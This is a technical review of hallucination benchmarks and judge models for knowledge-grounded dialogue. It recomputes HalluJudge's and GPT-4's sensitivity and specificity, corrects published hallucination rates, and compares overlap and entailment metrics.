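Human labels would not have been perfect either. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares a refined annotation of RAGTruth, a dataset of replies based on retrieved text, with the original labels by human experts. The two sets of labels differed on 1,546 replies, and the experts had marked no hallucination in 676 of those. The most common additions were generalisations that went beyond the source, errors with numbers or logic, and inferences stated as facts. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which covers another benchmark, individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after two rounds of training. However, they had to read long documents, and HalluDial's short snippets should be much easier to check.

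### GPT-4 against its own labels

Luo and colleagues also ran GPT-4 as an ordinary judge on the test set, and the results are a better test of the labels than the human ratings. GPT-4 had the same definition of hallucination but not the reference reply or the worked examples. On the spontaneous replies, which GPT-4 had labelled itself, its accuracy was 82.15%. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 76%.

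The average recall over the two classes was 66.46%. Together with the base rate, this is enough to work out how many of its own hallucination labels GPT-4 recovered. Write $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity. Then

$$A = bs + (1-b)c, \qquad R = \frac{s+c}{2},$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $R$ is average recall. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{2R(1-b) - A}{1-2b} = \frac{1.3292 \times 0.7635 - 0.8215}{0.5270} \approx 0.37,$$

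and $c$ is about 0.96. So GPT-4 recovered about 37% of its hallucination labels and 96% of its clean ones. The calculation assumes that the test set has the same base rate as the whole spontaneous part. That seems safe, because Llama-2-7B, which flagged practically everything, had an accuracy of 23.8%. The result also reproduces the published macro F1 of 69.25 almost exactly.

GPT-4's agreement with itself, corrected for chance, is a kappa of about 0.40. It flagged about 24% of the replies when it had the reference and the examples, and about 12% when it had neither. Changing the prompt can therefore double or halve the five models' measured hallucination rate, even with the same judge, replies and definition. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-4-0125 and GPT-4o, also recovered less than half of the labels by the same calculation (46% and 45%).

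### What the reference reply may have changed

The extra help may have let GPT-4 detect real errors that it otherwise misses. The induced part offers some support for this, because GPT-4 as an ordinary judge passed 98% of the clean replies there but caught only 64% of the errors it had written. When Luo and colleagues showed it a clean reply and a hallucinated one side by side, it picked out the hallucinated one 88% of the time. If it had judged the two separately and picked one at random whenever its verdicts matched, it would have been right about 81% of the time. Seeing a clean reply apparently makes GPT-4 a little better at detecting an error.

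The reference may also have led GPT-4 to treat harmless differences as errors. FaithDial's replies often use only part of the snippet. The reference for the internet snippet says that more people went online after some restrictions ended in 1995, but leaves out commercial traffic. A reply that mentions commercial traffic would be just as faithful, but it would contain something the reference lacks.

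Other studies suggest that judges do make this kind of mistake. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared answers to open questions with stored reference answers. Of 624 answers, this method wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete, and wrongly accepted 5. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave models a deliberately false solution to grade by. The models' average error rose to between 22% and 38% of the marks, compared with about 5% for human markers, and some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution.

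However, judge models do not always follow the reference. When *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, many judge models ignored the replacements and relied on information learned in training. This should rarely happen on HalluDial, because its references seldom conflict with general knowledge. GPT-4 could also check replies against the snippet, which should have made it less strict than judges that have only a reference.

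Luo and colleagues did not test the reference and the examples separately, so it is hard to tell how much each effect contributed. The most direct check would be whether the explanations for replies that GPT-4 flagged only when given the reference and examples describe a real conflict with the snippet. Until someone does this, a disagreement between a judge and a spontaneous label is weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

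### Surface cues in the induced errors

The induced labels do not depend on GPT-4's verdicts, but they mark hallucinations that researchers constructed. In *Mycelium* (2026), Belikova and Rykov call such hallucinations synthetic and distinguish them from natural ones, which models produce in normal use, as in HalluDial's spontaneous part. They warn that synthetic errors may contain traces of how they were made, so a detector that does well on them may not do well on natural errors.

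In the induced part, GPT-4 wrote every hallucinated reply and people wrote the clean ones, so a trained classifier could score well by recognising GPT-4's style without looking at the snippet. The instructions on tone and length should make this harder, but they may not prevent it. The reply in the record above ends with "actually", and so does the first sentence of another printed contradiction, in which Chicago is "quite small, actually", though two examples are too few to show that GPT-4 does this habitually.

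Other datasets also contain strong cues of this kind. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested a detector based only on surface text, using four datasets that pair correct answers with hallucinated ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, was between 0.69 and 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often predicts hallucination as well as more elaborate methods do. Hallucinated answers tended to be longer, including in HaluEval, an earlier benchmark with model-written errors.

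Length could mislead a judge on HalluDial in a different way. The spontaneous replies can be up to 80 words long. FaithDial's replies average about 20 words, and the induced errors have to stay close to that length. A short reply is therefore more likely to come from the induced part, where two thirds of the replies are hallucinated, so a judge trained on both parts could learn to treat shortness as a sign of hallucination.

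Testing a classifier on the replies without the snippet or the conversation would show how well such cues predict the label. On the induced part, labelling every reply a hallucination already scores 66.7%, so a score well above that would point to cues in the wording. Luo and colleagues report no such test.

Training on planted errors can still work. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that one model had planted in reviews of scientific papers. The detectors did about as well on errors planted by two other models, so they had not just learned the first model's style. The best evidence comes from 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 genuine hallucinations. One detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews, or about 250, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

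How well HalluDial results carry over to other systems also depends on the mix of errors. HalluDial's induced errors are half contradictions and half additions by design. Cho and colleagues instead had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reply freely in the same 404 sample conversations. A judge model counted 282 failures among the 808 replies, but 247 were refusals to answer when the documents had the answer, or answers when they did not. Only 19 were contradictions and 13 were unverifiable additions. In a financial chatbot already in use, unverifiable additions outnumbered contradictions by 82 to 45. HalluDial has no label for a needless refusal, so a wizard that says it doesn't know when the answer is in the snippet would normally pass, because it makes no unsupported claim about the topic.

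When a single model writes all the errors, it is also hard to know how difficult they are to detect. Cho and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to plant errors in the same conversations. On replies that did not address the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 as a detector when GPT-4o had written them, but 0.68 when Gemini 2.5 Flash had, because the latter were subtler.

### What HalluDial takes over from FaithDial

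Dziri and colleagues found a 5.6% hallucination rate in their sample of FaithDial. If that rate holds for the training set, about 1,000 of the 18,357 cases labelled clean in HalluDial contain hallucinations by FaithDial's standard. A judge that applied this standard perfectly would flag them all and lose 5.6 percentage points of specificity.

As an ordinary judge, GPT-4 flagged only about 2% of these replies. It may have missed most of the errors, or accepted them because HalluDial's definition allows support from the conversation as well as the snippet. GPT-4 also used these replies as references when it labelled the spontaneous part, so an unsupported claim in a reference could have made a similar claim in a model's reply look acceptable.

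The overlap with FaithDial's training set complicates comparisons between scorers. FaithCritic, the classifier trained on FaithDial data, was probably trained on many of HalluDial's clean replies as examples of faithfulness, so its score on HalluDial would partly reflect memory of those replies.

HalluDial's own division into training and test data has a similar problem. Luo and colleagues split the data at random in a ratio of 6 to 4. If they had kept the five replies to each context together, the size of the spontaneous training set would be a multiple of five. Luo and colleagues give it as 55,071 in the repository, so at least one context is on both sides. If they assigned each reply independently, the expected share of such contexts is

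$$1 - 0.6^5 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.91.$$

With four or five turns per conversation, almost every conversation would then be in both the training and test sets. The induced training set has 33,042 replies, a multiple of three, so its size is consistent with either kind of split. If it was also split by reply, 72% of the contexts would be in both sets, and a judge could be trained on the clean reply to a context and tested on a corrupted version of that reply.

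This does not affect models that judge from a prompt alone, but it can inflate the scores of a judge trained on HalluDial. A stricter split would keep all turns of a conversation on the same side. The dialogue number in the files may not be enough for this, because it seems to identify a single turn: according to the repository, records with the same number share both the snippet and the history. A user may have to match the turns to FaithDial's conversations first.

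## Training a judge model and reading its hallucination rates

FaithDial and HalluDial each come with a judge model trained on their labels. A system's reported hallucination rate is the share of its replies that the judge flags, so it also depends on how many hallucinations the judge misses and how many clean replies it flags. HalluJudge, the HalluDial judge, misses so many hallucinations that the published rates are only about a quarter of what HalluDial's own labels imply.

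### FaithCritic

FaithCritic is a classifier that predicts whether a snippet supports a reply. Dziri and colleagues built it on RoBERTa-large, a general language model from 2019. Anyone can download it as McGill NLP's *roberta-large-faithcritic* (2022) under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

In the usage example, McGill NLP gives the classifier a snippet that defines a cardigan as a knitted garment with an open front, and a reply that adds buttons. The example does not include any conversation, so FaithCritic has no way to tell whom "he" refers to in a reply or whether the reply answers the question. (The example also loads the model with a general-purpose class, AutoModel, which leaves out the final layer that produces the verdict. Users need the library's class for sequence classification instead.)

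Dziri and colleagues trained FaithCritic on 34,000 pairs of a snippet and a reply. The 14,000 hallucinated replies are originals from Wizard of Wikipedia that FaithDial's workers labelled as hallucinations. The 20,000 faithful ones are the workers' edited replies and originals they labelled as entailed. Neither group includes generic replies such as "That's nice", so the classifier had little chance to learn how to classify small talk.

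These counts are close to what FaithDial's training set alone would supply. If 71.4% of its 18,357 wizard turns were hallucinated, it contains about 13,100 hallucinations, and the edited replies and faithful originals come to about 19,400. This fits the suspicion that the classifier was trained on most of HalluDial's clean replies.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on three other datasets. DECODE and DNLI are for detecting contradictions within a conversation, and MNLI is a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment.

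| Training data | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Accuracy on BEGIN (%) | Accuracy on FaithCritic's test data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 62.5 | 58.8 | 38.5 |
| DNLI | 52.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |
| MNLI | 93.1 | 61.1 | 81.6 |
| FaithCritic | 74.7 | 71.6 | 86.5 |

If the test data have the same mix as the training data, a classifier that always answered "faithful" would score about 59%, and one that always answered "hallucinated" would score about 41%. The classifiers trained on DECODE and DNLI score lower than both. They were trained to detect when a speaker contradicts an earlier remark, which evidently did not prepare them well to check a reply against a source.

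The MNLI classifier scored 81.6% on FaithDial without training on it, so training on FaithDial adds only 4.9 points. Part of that gain may come from recognising the style of the ten editors. BEGIN is a better test because the editors wrote none of its replies, and FaithCritic beats the MNLI classifier there by 10.5 points. So FaithCritic did learn something about how replies use a source, although it still misclassifies more than a quarter of BEGIN. Dziri and colleagues report a gain of "12.8 F1" on BEGIN, which matches the gap in accuracy between FaithCritic and DECODE.

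Dziri and colleagues also used FaithCritic to score dialogue systems. T5, a Google language model, had 46.5% of its replies flagged as hallucinated when trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and 4.3% when trained on FaithDial. The rate was 1.4% for a variant also trained to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones.

These rates are lower than an accuracy of 86.5% would suggest. If FaithCritic erred equally often on faithful and hallucinated replies, it would flag about 13.5% of a perfect system's replies. It must therefore wrongly flag a much smaller share of the replies scored here, and it probably misses many hallucinations too, since human raters found them in about a fifth of these replies. One likely reason is that models trained on FaithDial write like the edited replies, which FaithCritic learned to classify as faithful. Dziri and colleagues don't report sensitivity and specificity separately,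 so readers can't correct the rates.

Papers also report the classifier's output in two ways. Dziri and colleagues' "Critic" is the share of replies that the classifier flags, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues' "F-Critic" is the average entailment score, so higher is better. A reply with a score of 0.6 would pass under the first method but count as only 0.6 in the average under the second, so subtracting one number from 100 does not give the other.

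### HalluJudge and its headline score

Luo and colleagues built HalluJudge by training Llama-2-7B on 60% of HalluDial, or 88,113 labelled replies. Unlike FaithCritic, HalluJudge generates its verdict as text, and it can locate and explain the error. Training took two passes over the data on eight GPUs, and the published results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

On the whole test set, HalluJudge had a macro F1 of 84.92, compared with 80.16 for the best version of GPT-4 and 78.84 for GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues conclude that HalluJudge is an excellent detector and that HalluDial's data are of high quality. But HalluJudge was trained on tens of thousands of labels made in the same way as the test labels, while the GPT models had only a prompt with the definition. A judge trained on labels also learns to reproduce their mistakes, so its agreement with more labels of the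 same kind is weak evidence that the labels are right.

The headline score also averages two very different results. The sensitivity and specificity in the table below are calculated from the published accuracy and average recall, as they were for GPT-4 in the previous section.

| Judge | Part of the test set | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
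| HalluJudge | Induced | 98.26 | 98.05 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| HalluJudge | Spontaneous | 79.42 | 58.60 | 18.1 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4-0125 | Induced | 81.30 | 80.51 | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4-0125 | Spontaneous | 82.39 | 72.18 | 45.9 | 93.7 |

HalluJudge is nearly perfect on the induced part of the data, where GPT-4 wrote errors on request. But on errors that models made while trying to answer well, its macro F1 is more than ten points below that of each of the three GPT-4 versions tested, including GPT-4o. Its overall lead comes entirely from the induced part, where the wording may reveal the label and the judge may have trained on other replies to the same snippet.

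The induced part makes up 37% of the test replies but 63% of the hallucinations, which raises HalluJudge's sensitivity over the whole test set to 68%. No ordinary system produces such a mix, so the spontaneous results are more relevant to anyone who wants to measure one.

### Transfer to HaluEval

Luo and colleagues also tested HalluJudge on HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark with separate sets for dialogue, question answering and summaries. Each set has 10,000 hallucinated and 10,000 clean texts, so a judge that gave the same answer every time would score 50%.

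| HaluEval set | HalluJudge accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5-turbo accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 82.64 | 76.30 |
| Question answering | 71.34 | 74.47 |
| Summaries | 59.54 | 58.53 |

The comparison leaves out GPT-4 because Luo and colleagues limited it to models with similar overall costs. They describe the results as robust generalisation, which is fair for dialogue, where the published F1 scores imply a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 85%. Still, both were above 97% on the induced part of HalluDial, so the drop is large. The two datasets differ in several ways, but one would expect a drop this large if HalluJudge had partly learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes errors in response to HalluDial's prompts.

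The other two results are worse than they look. The published averages are possible only if HalluJudge got almost every text in one class right but, in the other class, only about 43% for question answering and about 19% for summaries. The averages don't show which class is which, so HalluJudge either missed about 81% of the hallucinated summaries or flagged about 81% of the clean ones. In either case, an evaluator could not use the hallucination rate it reports for summaries.

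Results on HaluEval don't show how well HalluJudge performs on ordinary replies. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote most of HaluEval's hallucinations for the benchmark, so they resemble the induced part of HalluDial, where HalluJudge is strong. Luo and colleagues report no test on natural errors from outside HalluDial.

### How many hallucinations HalluJudge misses

The figures for the spontaneous part deserve a closer look because they determine how to read every rate that HalluJudge reports. With an accuracy of 79.42%, an average recall of 58.26% and a base rate of 23.65%, the sensitivity is

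$$s = \frac{2 \times 0.5826 \times 0.7635 - 0.7942}{1 - 2 \times 0.2365} \approx 0.181,$$

and the specificity is $c = 2 \times 0.5826 - 0.181 \approx 0.984$. As before, the calculation assumes that the test set has the same base rate as the whole spontaneous part. The result implies a macro F1 of 58.7, very close to the published 58.60. For 10,000 spontaneous replies, it gives the following counts.

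| HalluDial's label | HalluJudge flags | HalluJudge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (2,365) | 428 | 1,937 |
| Clean (7,635) | 121 | 7,514 |

HalluJudge misses more than four in five of the hallucinations. Its accuracy is still 79.42% because passing every reply would already score about 76%. When it does flag a reply, the label agrees nearly four times in five. HalluJudge is therefore reasonable for finding examples of hallucinations to read, but poor for counting them.

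Luo and colleagues suggest that the model is too small to judge the spontaneous errors well. That may be part of the reason, but HalluJudge also has to give a single answer, which probably matters too. Suppose GPT-4 had flagged hallucinations in 40% of the training replies that resemble a new reply. The most likely label for the new reply is then "No", so a well-trained judge that has to pick one answer will answer "No" for every such reply and miss the 40% that are hallucinated. This happens more often when the labels are harder to predict, as HalluDial's spontaneous labels are. Without the reference reply and the worked examples, even GPT-4 recovered only about 37% of its own hallucination labels.

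An evaluator who runs the model locally could avoid this problem by averaging the judge's probability of "Yes" instead of counting its answers. If those probabilities are accurate, the average will be close to the true label rate even when few replies get a "Yes". Luo and colleagues do not report testing this method, so it would first need to be checked against labelled replies.

### The published rates and how to correct them

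A judge with these error rates should flag

$$0.2365 \times 0.181 + 0.7635 \times 0.016 \approx 0.055$$

of the spontaneous replies, or about 5.5%. This prediction can be checked, because Luo and colleagues used HalluJudge to measure the hallucination rates of 21 models. They used the same snippets, prompt and temperature as for the spontaneous part. The table shows 11 of the models. All of them are now outdated, so the rates matter only as an example of how to read such a table. "Reference history" means that earlier wizard turns came from FaithDial, and "own history" means that the model under test had written them.

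| Model | Turns, reference history (%) | Turns, own history (%) | Dialogues, reference history (%) | Dialogues, own history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.87 | 10.62 | 36.96 | 36.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.10 | 9.09 | 35.11 | 32.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 9.81 | 8.52 | 34.35 | 31.14 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.39 | 4.31 | 17.68 | 17.39 |
| Vicuna-13B | 7.01 | 6.40 | 26.32 | 24.81 |
| Vicuna-33B | 6.10 | 5.08 | 23.97 | 20.14 |
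| Mistral-7B | 3.14 | 2.74 | 12.91 | 11.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.79 | 3.17 | 13.43 | 12.62 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 5.52 | 5.52 | 22.72 | 22.33 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 8.85 | 6.70 | 32.90 | 26.01 |
| GPT-4o | 2.77 | 2.53 | 11.70 | 10.75 |

Five of these models wrote the spontaneous replies: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-33B, Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Their turn rates with the reference history average 5.97%, close to the predicted 5.5%. According to GPT-4's labels, the same models hallucinated in 23.65% of their replies under the same conditions, about four times the average turn rate. Luo and colleagues don't discuss the difference. They conclude from the lower figures that most models hallucinate relatively little when given suitable knowledge.

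Researchers who use imperfect medical tests have long had a way to correct for this. Write $p$ for the share of replies that the judge flags and $b$ for the share that are really hallucinated. The judge flags a proportion $s$ of the hallucinated replies and $1-c$ of the clean ones, so

$$p = bs + (1-b)(1-c), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad b = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as judges. (They count correct replies as positive, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.) For the average of the five models, it gives

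$$b = \frac{0.0597 + 0.984 - 1}{0.181 + 0.984 - 1} \approx 0.265,$$

with the unrounded values of $s$ and $c$. So HalluJudge's 5.97% corresponds to a rate of about 26% or 27%, close to the labels' 23.65%.

This corrected figure is a recalculation and does not appear in the paper. It is not independent evidence that the five models hallucinated in a quarter of their replies, because the labels' base rate was used to calculate $s$ and $c$. The agreement only shows that HalluJudge's misses are enough to explain the gap between the two rates. Both rates depend on GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 flagged only about 12% of the spontaneous replies when it judged them without the reference and the examples. The models' measured hallucination rate is therefore about 6%, 12% or 24%, depending on the judge and its prompt, and there is no human count to show which is most accurate.

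The formula also gives the range of rates that a judge can report. With these error rates, HalluJudge would flag about 1.6% of replies from a system that never hallucinated and about 18% from one that hallucinated in every reply. All 21 published turn rates fall within this range, from 2.77% for GPT-4o to 13.38% for Qwen1.5-7B, an open model from 2024. A reported rate of 13% therefore does not mean that a model is right in about 87% of its replies.

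Lee and colleagues also work out when an uncorrected rate is too high and when it is too low. For HalluJudge, misses and false alarms cancel out at a true hallucination rate of about 1.9%. Above that, misses outnumber false alarms, so the reported rate is too low.

### Why the corrected rates cannot rank models

Applied to individual models in the table, the formula gives about 9% for Mistral-7B, 50% for Llama-2-70B and 71% for Qwen1.5-7B, but these estimates are very sensitive to errors in its inputs. The formula divides by $s + c - 1$, which is only about 0.165 here, so it multiplies every input error by about six. If the specificity were 97.4% instead of 98.4%, the average for the five models would fall from about 27% to 22%, and at 99.4% it would rise to 31%. With the same changes, the Mistral-7B estimate would fall to 4% or rise to 15%.

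*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that the denominator must not be zero, as it would be if the judge's flags were unrelated to hallucination.

Random error in $s$ and $c$ is small, because the test set has more than 36,000 spontaneous replies. But both are averages over five models, and HalluJudge may detect some models' errors more easily than others'. Using the same values for every model rescales all the rates equally and leaves their order unchanged. Differences in $s$ and $c$ between models could change the order, but nobody has published them. For example, HalluJudge's rates for Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo differ by 0.65 points. If its specificity were 0.7 points lower on GPT-3.5-turbo's replies, that would explain the whole gap.

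*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined this problem in simulations and with real judge models. Fiedler calls the denominator $J$, after the statistician Youden, and recommends reporting it for each model before comparing corrected rates. In one test, two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges' $J$ values were 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared values of $s$ and $c$, one comparison showed the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. HalluJudge's 0.165 on spontaneous replies falls between the two judges' values on Gemma's answers.

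The simulations also suggest that correcting can make a comparison less accurate, as it did when $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. The PPI++ method performed much better, but it requires a new round of human labelling on the replies of every model in the comparison.

Measuring the error rates of a judge as weak as HalluJudge would take a lot of human labelling. Suppose an evaluator wants a 95% confidence interval 10 percentage points wide for the hallucination rate of a system that hallucinates in about a quarter of its replies. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the evaluator would need about 2,100 human-labelled replies, half of them hallucinated, even if the judge had scored an unlimited number of others. To find that many hallucinations, people would have to read about 4,000 random replies. They could get an equally narrow interval without HalluJudge by reading 300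 random replies and counting the hallucinations. With a better judge, in one of Lee and colleagues' examples where $J$ is 0.6, about 200 labelled replies are enough.

### Turn-level and dialogue-level rates

The table reports each rate in two ways. The turn-level rate is the share of replies that HalluJudge flags. The dialogue-level rate is the share of conversations with at least one flagged reply. The dialogue-level rate is always higher and sounds more alarming, mostly because a single flagged reply is enough to count the whole conversation.

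HalluDial has on average 4.48 wizard turns per dialogue. If errors occurred independently, a turn-level rate of 9.81%, as for Llama-2-70B, would lead to a dialogue-level rate of

$$1 - (1 - 0.0981)^{4.48} \approx 0.37.$$

Luo and colleagues report 34.35%. The prediction is also close for GPT-4o (12% predicted, 11.70% reported) and GPT-4-1106 (22% predicted, 22.72% reported). The largest relative gap in the table is for GPT-3.5-turbo, with 16% predicted and 13.43% reported.

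A reported rate below the prediction can mean that errors cluster in some conversations, which may happen because some topics or snippets are harder. Part of the gap is due to dialogues varying in length, which lowers the rate slightly even when errors are independent. The dialogue-level rates in this table add little information to the turn-level rates.

Dialogue-level rates depend heavily on conversation length. With ten turns instead of 4.48, the same turn-level rate of 9.81% would give a dialogue-level rate of about 64%. A dialogue-level rate from HalluDial is therefore not comparable with one from a dataset of longer conversations unless the evaluator cuts the longer conversations to the same number of turns.

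The judge's errors also add up over a conversation. At a specificity of 98.4%, HalluJudge would wrongly flag at least one reply in about 7% of a perfectly faithful system's dialogues, which is more than half of GPT-4o's dialogue-level rate of 11.70%. Missed hallucinations lower the dialogue-level rates by more than false flags raise them. If the hallucinations in HalluDial's labels were spread independently, about 70% of dialogues would contain at least one, but HalluJudge's dialogue-level rates for the five models that wrote the spontaneous replies average 22%.

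For 19 of the 21 models, the turn-level hallucination rate was lower when the model's own earlier replies filled the history. GPT-4-0125's rate, for example, fell from 8.85% to 6.70%. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model's own replies may help it hallucinate less, or that the difference reflects a loss of coherence in the dialogue. Another possible explanation is that HalluDial's definition lets a judge accept errors that a model repeats from its own earlier turns. An evaluator could test this by rejudging the same replies against the snippet alone.

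Luo and colleagues generated these replies at a temperature of 1.0. When they varied the temperature, the measured hallucination rates stayed fairly stable at low temperatures and then rose sharply. A model run at a lower temperature could therefore have a lower rate than this table shows.

### Obtaining HalluJudge

Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained their own version of HalluJudge, report that Luo and colleagues did not release its weights. In March 2026, Luo and colleagues' repository offered the dataset and scripts for testing Llama-2 as a judge, but it had no releases and did not mention the weights. An evaluator who wants HalluJudge therefore has to train it on HalluDial, whose licence (CC BY-NC-SA) excludes commercial use.

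Yang and colleagues followed the published training settings but started from Llama-3-8B, which is newer and slightly larger than Llama-2-7B. Their metric, "H-Judge", is the share of replies that their judge passes. They report no accuracy for the new judge in their description of the metric, so readers don't know its sensitivity or specificity.

H-Judge, the retrained version, seems to behave quite differently from the original HalluJudge. In one test on Wizard of Wikipedia, it passed 66.5% of the replies that Llama-2-7B had written with a fairly random sampling method and flagged the other 33.5%. The original, with a sensitivity of 18%, would flag at most about 18% of any set of replies like HalluDial's spontaneous ones. Either H-Judge catches a much larger share of hallucinations, or the errors in this test were easier to spot. The correction for the original HalluJudge therefore does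 not apply to H-Judge scores, and anyone who trains another version will have to measure its error rates.

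## Scoring faithfulness with overlap, entailment and claim checking

Many scorers, unlike FaithCritic and HalluJudge, need no training on labels from FaithDial or HalluDial. They range from methods that count shared words, which takes almost no compute, to methods that call a large language model several times for each reply.

Two replies show how differently these scorers behave. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) collected replies from two dialogue systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. One knowledge snippet reads "During that time, French cuisine was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine", and a system replied "in that time italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine". The reply takes almost all its words from the snippet but swaps the two cuisines. A faithful paraphrase of the same length, invented here for comparison, is "French cooking owed a lot to Italian food back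 then".

### Word overlap with the snippet

Token F1 counts the words that the reply and the snippet share. If a reply $u$ and a snippet $K$ have $m$ words in common, counting repeats, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{|u| + |K|},$$

where $|u|$ and $|K|$ are their lengths in words. The near-copy shares nine of its ten words with the 11-word snippet, so it scores 18/21, or 0.86. The paraphrase shares only "French" and "Italian" and scores 4/21, or 0.19. The false reply gets more than four times the score of the true one, because token F1 ignores word order.

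In Honovich and colleagues' data, faithful replies overlapped more with the snippet, on average, than unfaithful ones. The mean overlaps were 0.43 and 0.30 for one system, and 0.53 and 0.27 for the other. Overlap is a rough sign that a system used the snippet, because systems that use it tend to copy from it.

It is harder to say whether a high token F1 score is good. Dziri and colleagues mark higher scores as better in their FaithDial results, but they also praise one of their models for its low score, which they take as a sign that the model rephrases the snippet instead of copying it.

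### Embedding similarity: BERTScore and K-BP

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on its context. The precision form then finds the most similar snippet token for every token in the reply and averages the similarities:

$$P = \frac{1}{|u|} \sum_{i \in u} \max_{j \in K} \cos(h_i, h_j),$$

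where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors. The recall form starts from the snippet's tokens instead, and the usual BERTScore is the harmonic mean of the two.

Precision suits faithfulness better, since a faithful reply may leave out most of the snippet. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 metrics on 11 datasets, uses the precision form because it did better in preliminary experiments. Dialogue papers report precision against the snippet as K-BP.

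K-BP is impractical to compute by hand, but its formula suggests how the two replies would score. Nine of the near-copy's ten words also appear in the snippet, so it should score close to the maximum. The paraphrase gains something because "cooking" can pair with "cuisine", but this probably only narrows the gap. Averaging also hides small errors. A wrong year in a 20-word reply affects about one term in 20, and the wrong year's vector will still be quite similar to the right year's.

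### Overlap with the reference reply: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE come from machine translation and summarisation. On FaithDial, evaluators use them to compare a system's reply with the reference reply. BLEU is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\ e^{1 - |g|/|u|}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $g$ is the reference and $p_n$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word sequences that also occur in it. The first factor penalises replies shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and uses its length in place of $m$ in the F1 formula.

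Suppose the reference were "Did you know that Italian cooking strongly influenced French cuisine back then?" The near-copy shares five words with it in the same order (that, Italian, influenced, French, cuisine) and gets a ROUGE-L of 10/22, or 0.45. The paraphrase shares three and gets 0.27. BLEU is zero for both because neither reply has four consecutive words in common with the reference. Evaluators usually avoid these zeros by pooling the counts over a test set.

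A reference is only one of many good replies, so these scores penalise a system that uses another fact from the snippet or asks a different question. They also reward a system for phrasing its replies like the ten editors, whether or not its claims are supported.

In Dziri and colleagues' results for T5, some of these scores change little even when faithfulness changes a lot. The table also includes Q², which is explained below in the section on question answering.

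| Score | T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with the snippet | 61.7 | 59.2 |
| BERTScore with the snippet | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| BLEU with the reference | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| ROUGE with the reference | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| Q² | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| Replies flagged by FaithCritic (%) | 46.5 | 4.3 |
| Replies with a hallucination, by human raters (%) | 55.8 | 23.2 |

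The human-judged hallucination rate fell by more than half, but BERTScore stayed the same, token F1 worsened, and BLEU and ROUGE rose by about a point.

### General entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes the snippet as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. It outputs probabilities for entailment ($e$), contradiction ($c$) and neutral (neither of the two), which add up to 1. The score is usually $e$. Unlike word overlap, this score can in principle distinguish "A influenced B" from "B influenced A".

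Small talk causes the typical error. In one reply in Honovich and colleagues' data, the speaker says they love American pancakes and compares them to Scotch pancakes. The snippet supports only the comparison, so a classifier that works correctly will reject the reply, but the annotators ignored the opinion and labelled the reply faithful.

Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, measured this effect by correlating scores with the use of the word "I". In the same data, human labels were almost uncorrelated with it (a Kendall's tau of −0.03), but an ordinary classifier tended to give lower scores when "I" appeared (−0.32). A classifier about 30 times as large was no better (−0.40).

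The modified classifier differs from the ordinary one in three ways. It was trained further on examples with conversational phrases added and the labels unchanged, so that it would learn to ignore such phrases. Its score is $e - c$ instead of $e$. It also averages 15 predictions, each made with different parts of the network randomly switched off. The table gives the AUROC on three dialogue datasets, multiplied by 100.

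| Scorer | Parameters (millions) | BEGIN, early version | DialFact | Honovich and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 930 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 80.9 |
| T5 entailment classifier | 11,000 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 72.7 |
| Smaller classifier | 350 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 79.8 |
| Smaller classifier with the three changes | 350 | 79.3 | 92.5 | 89.4 |

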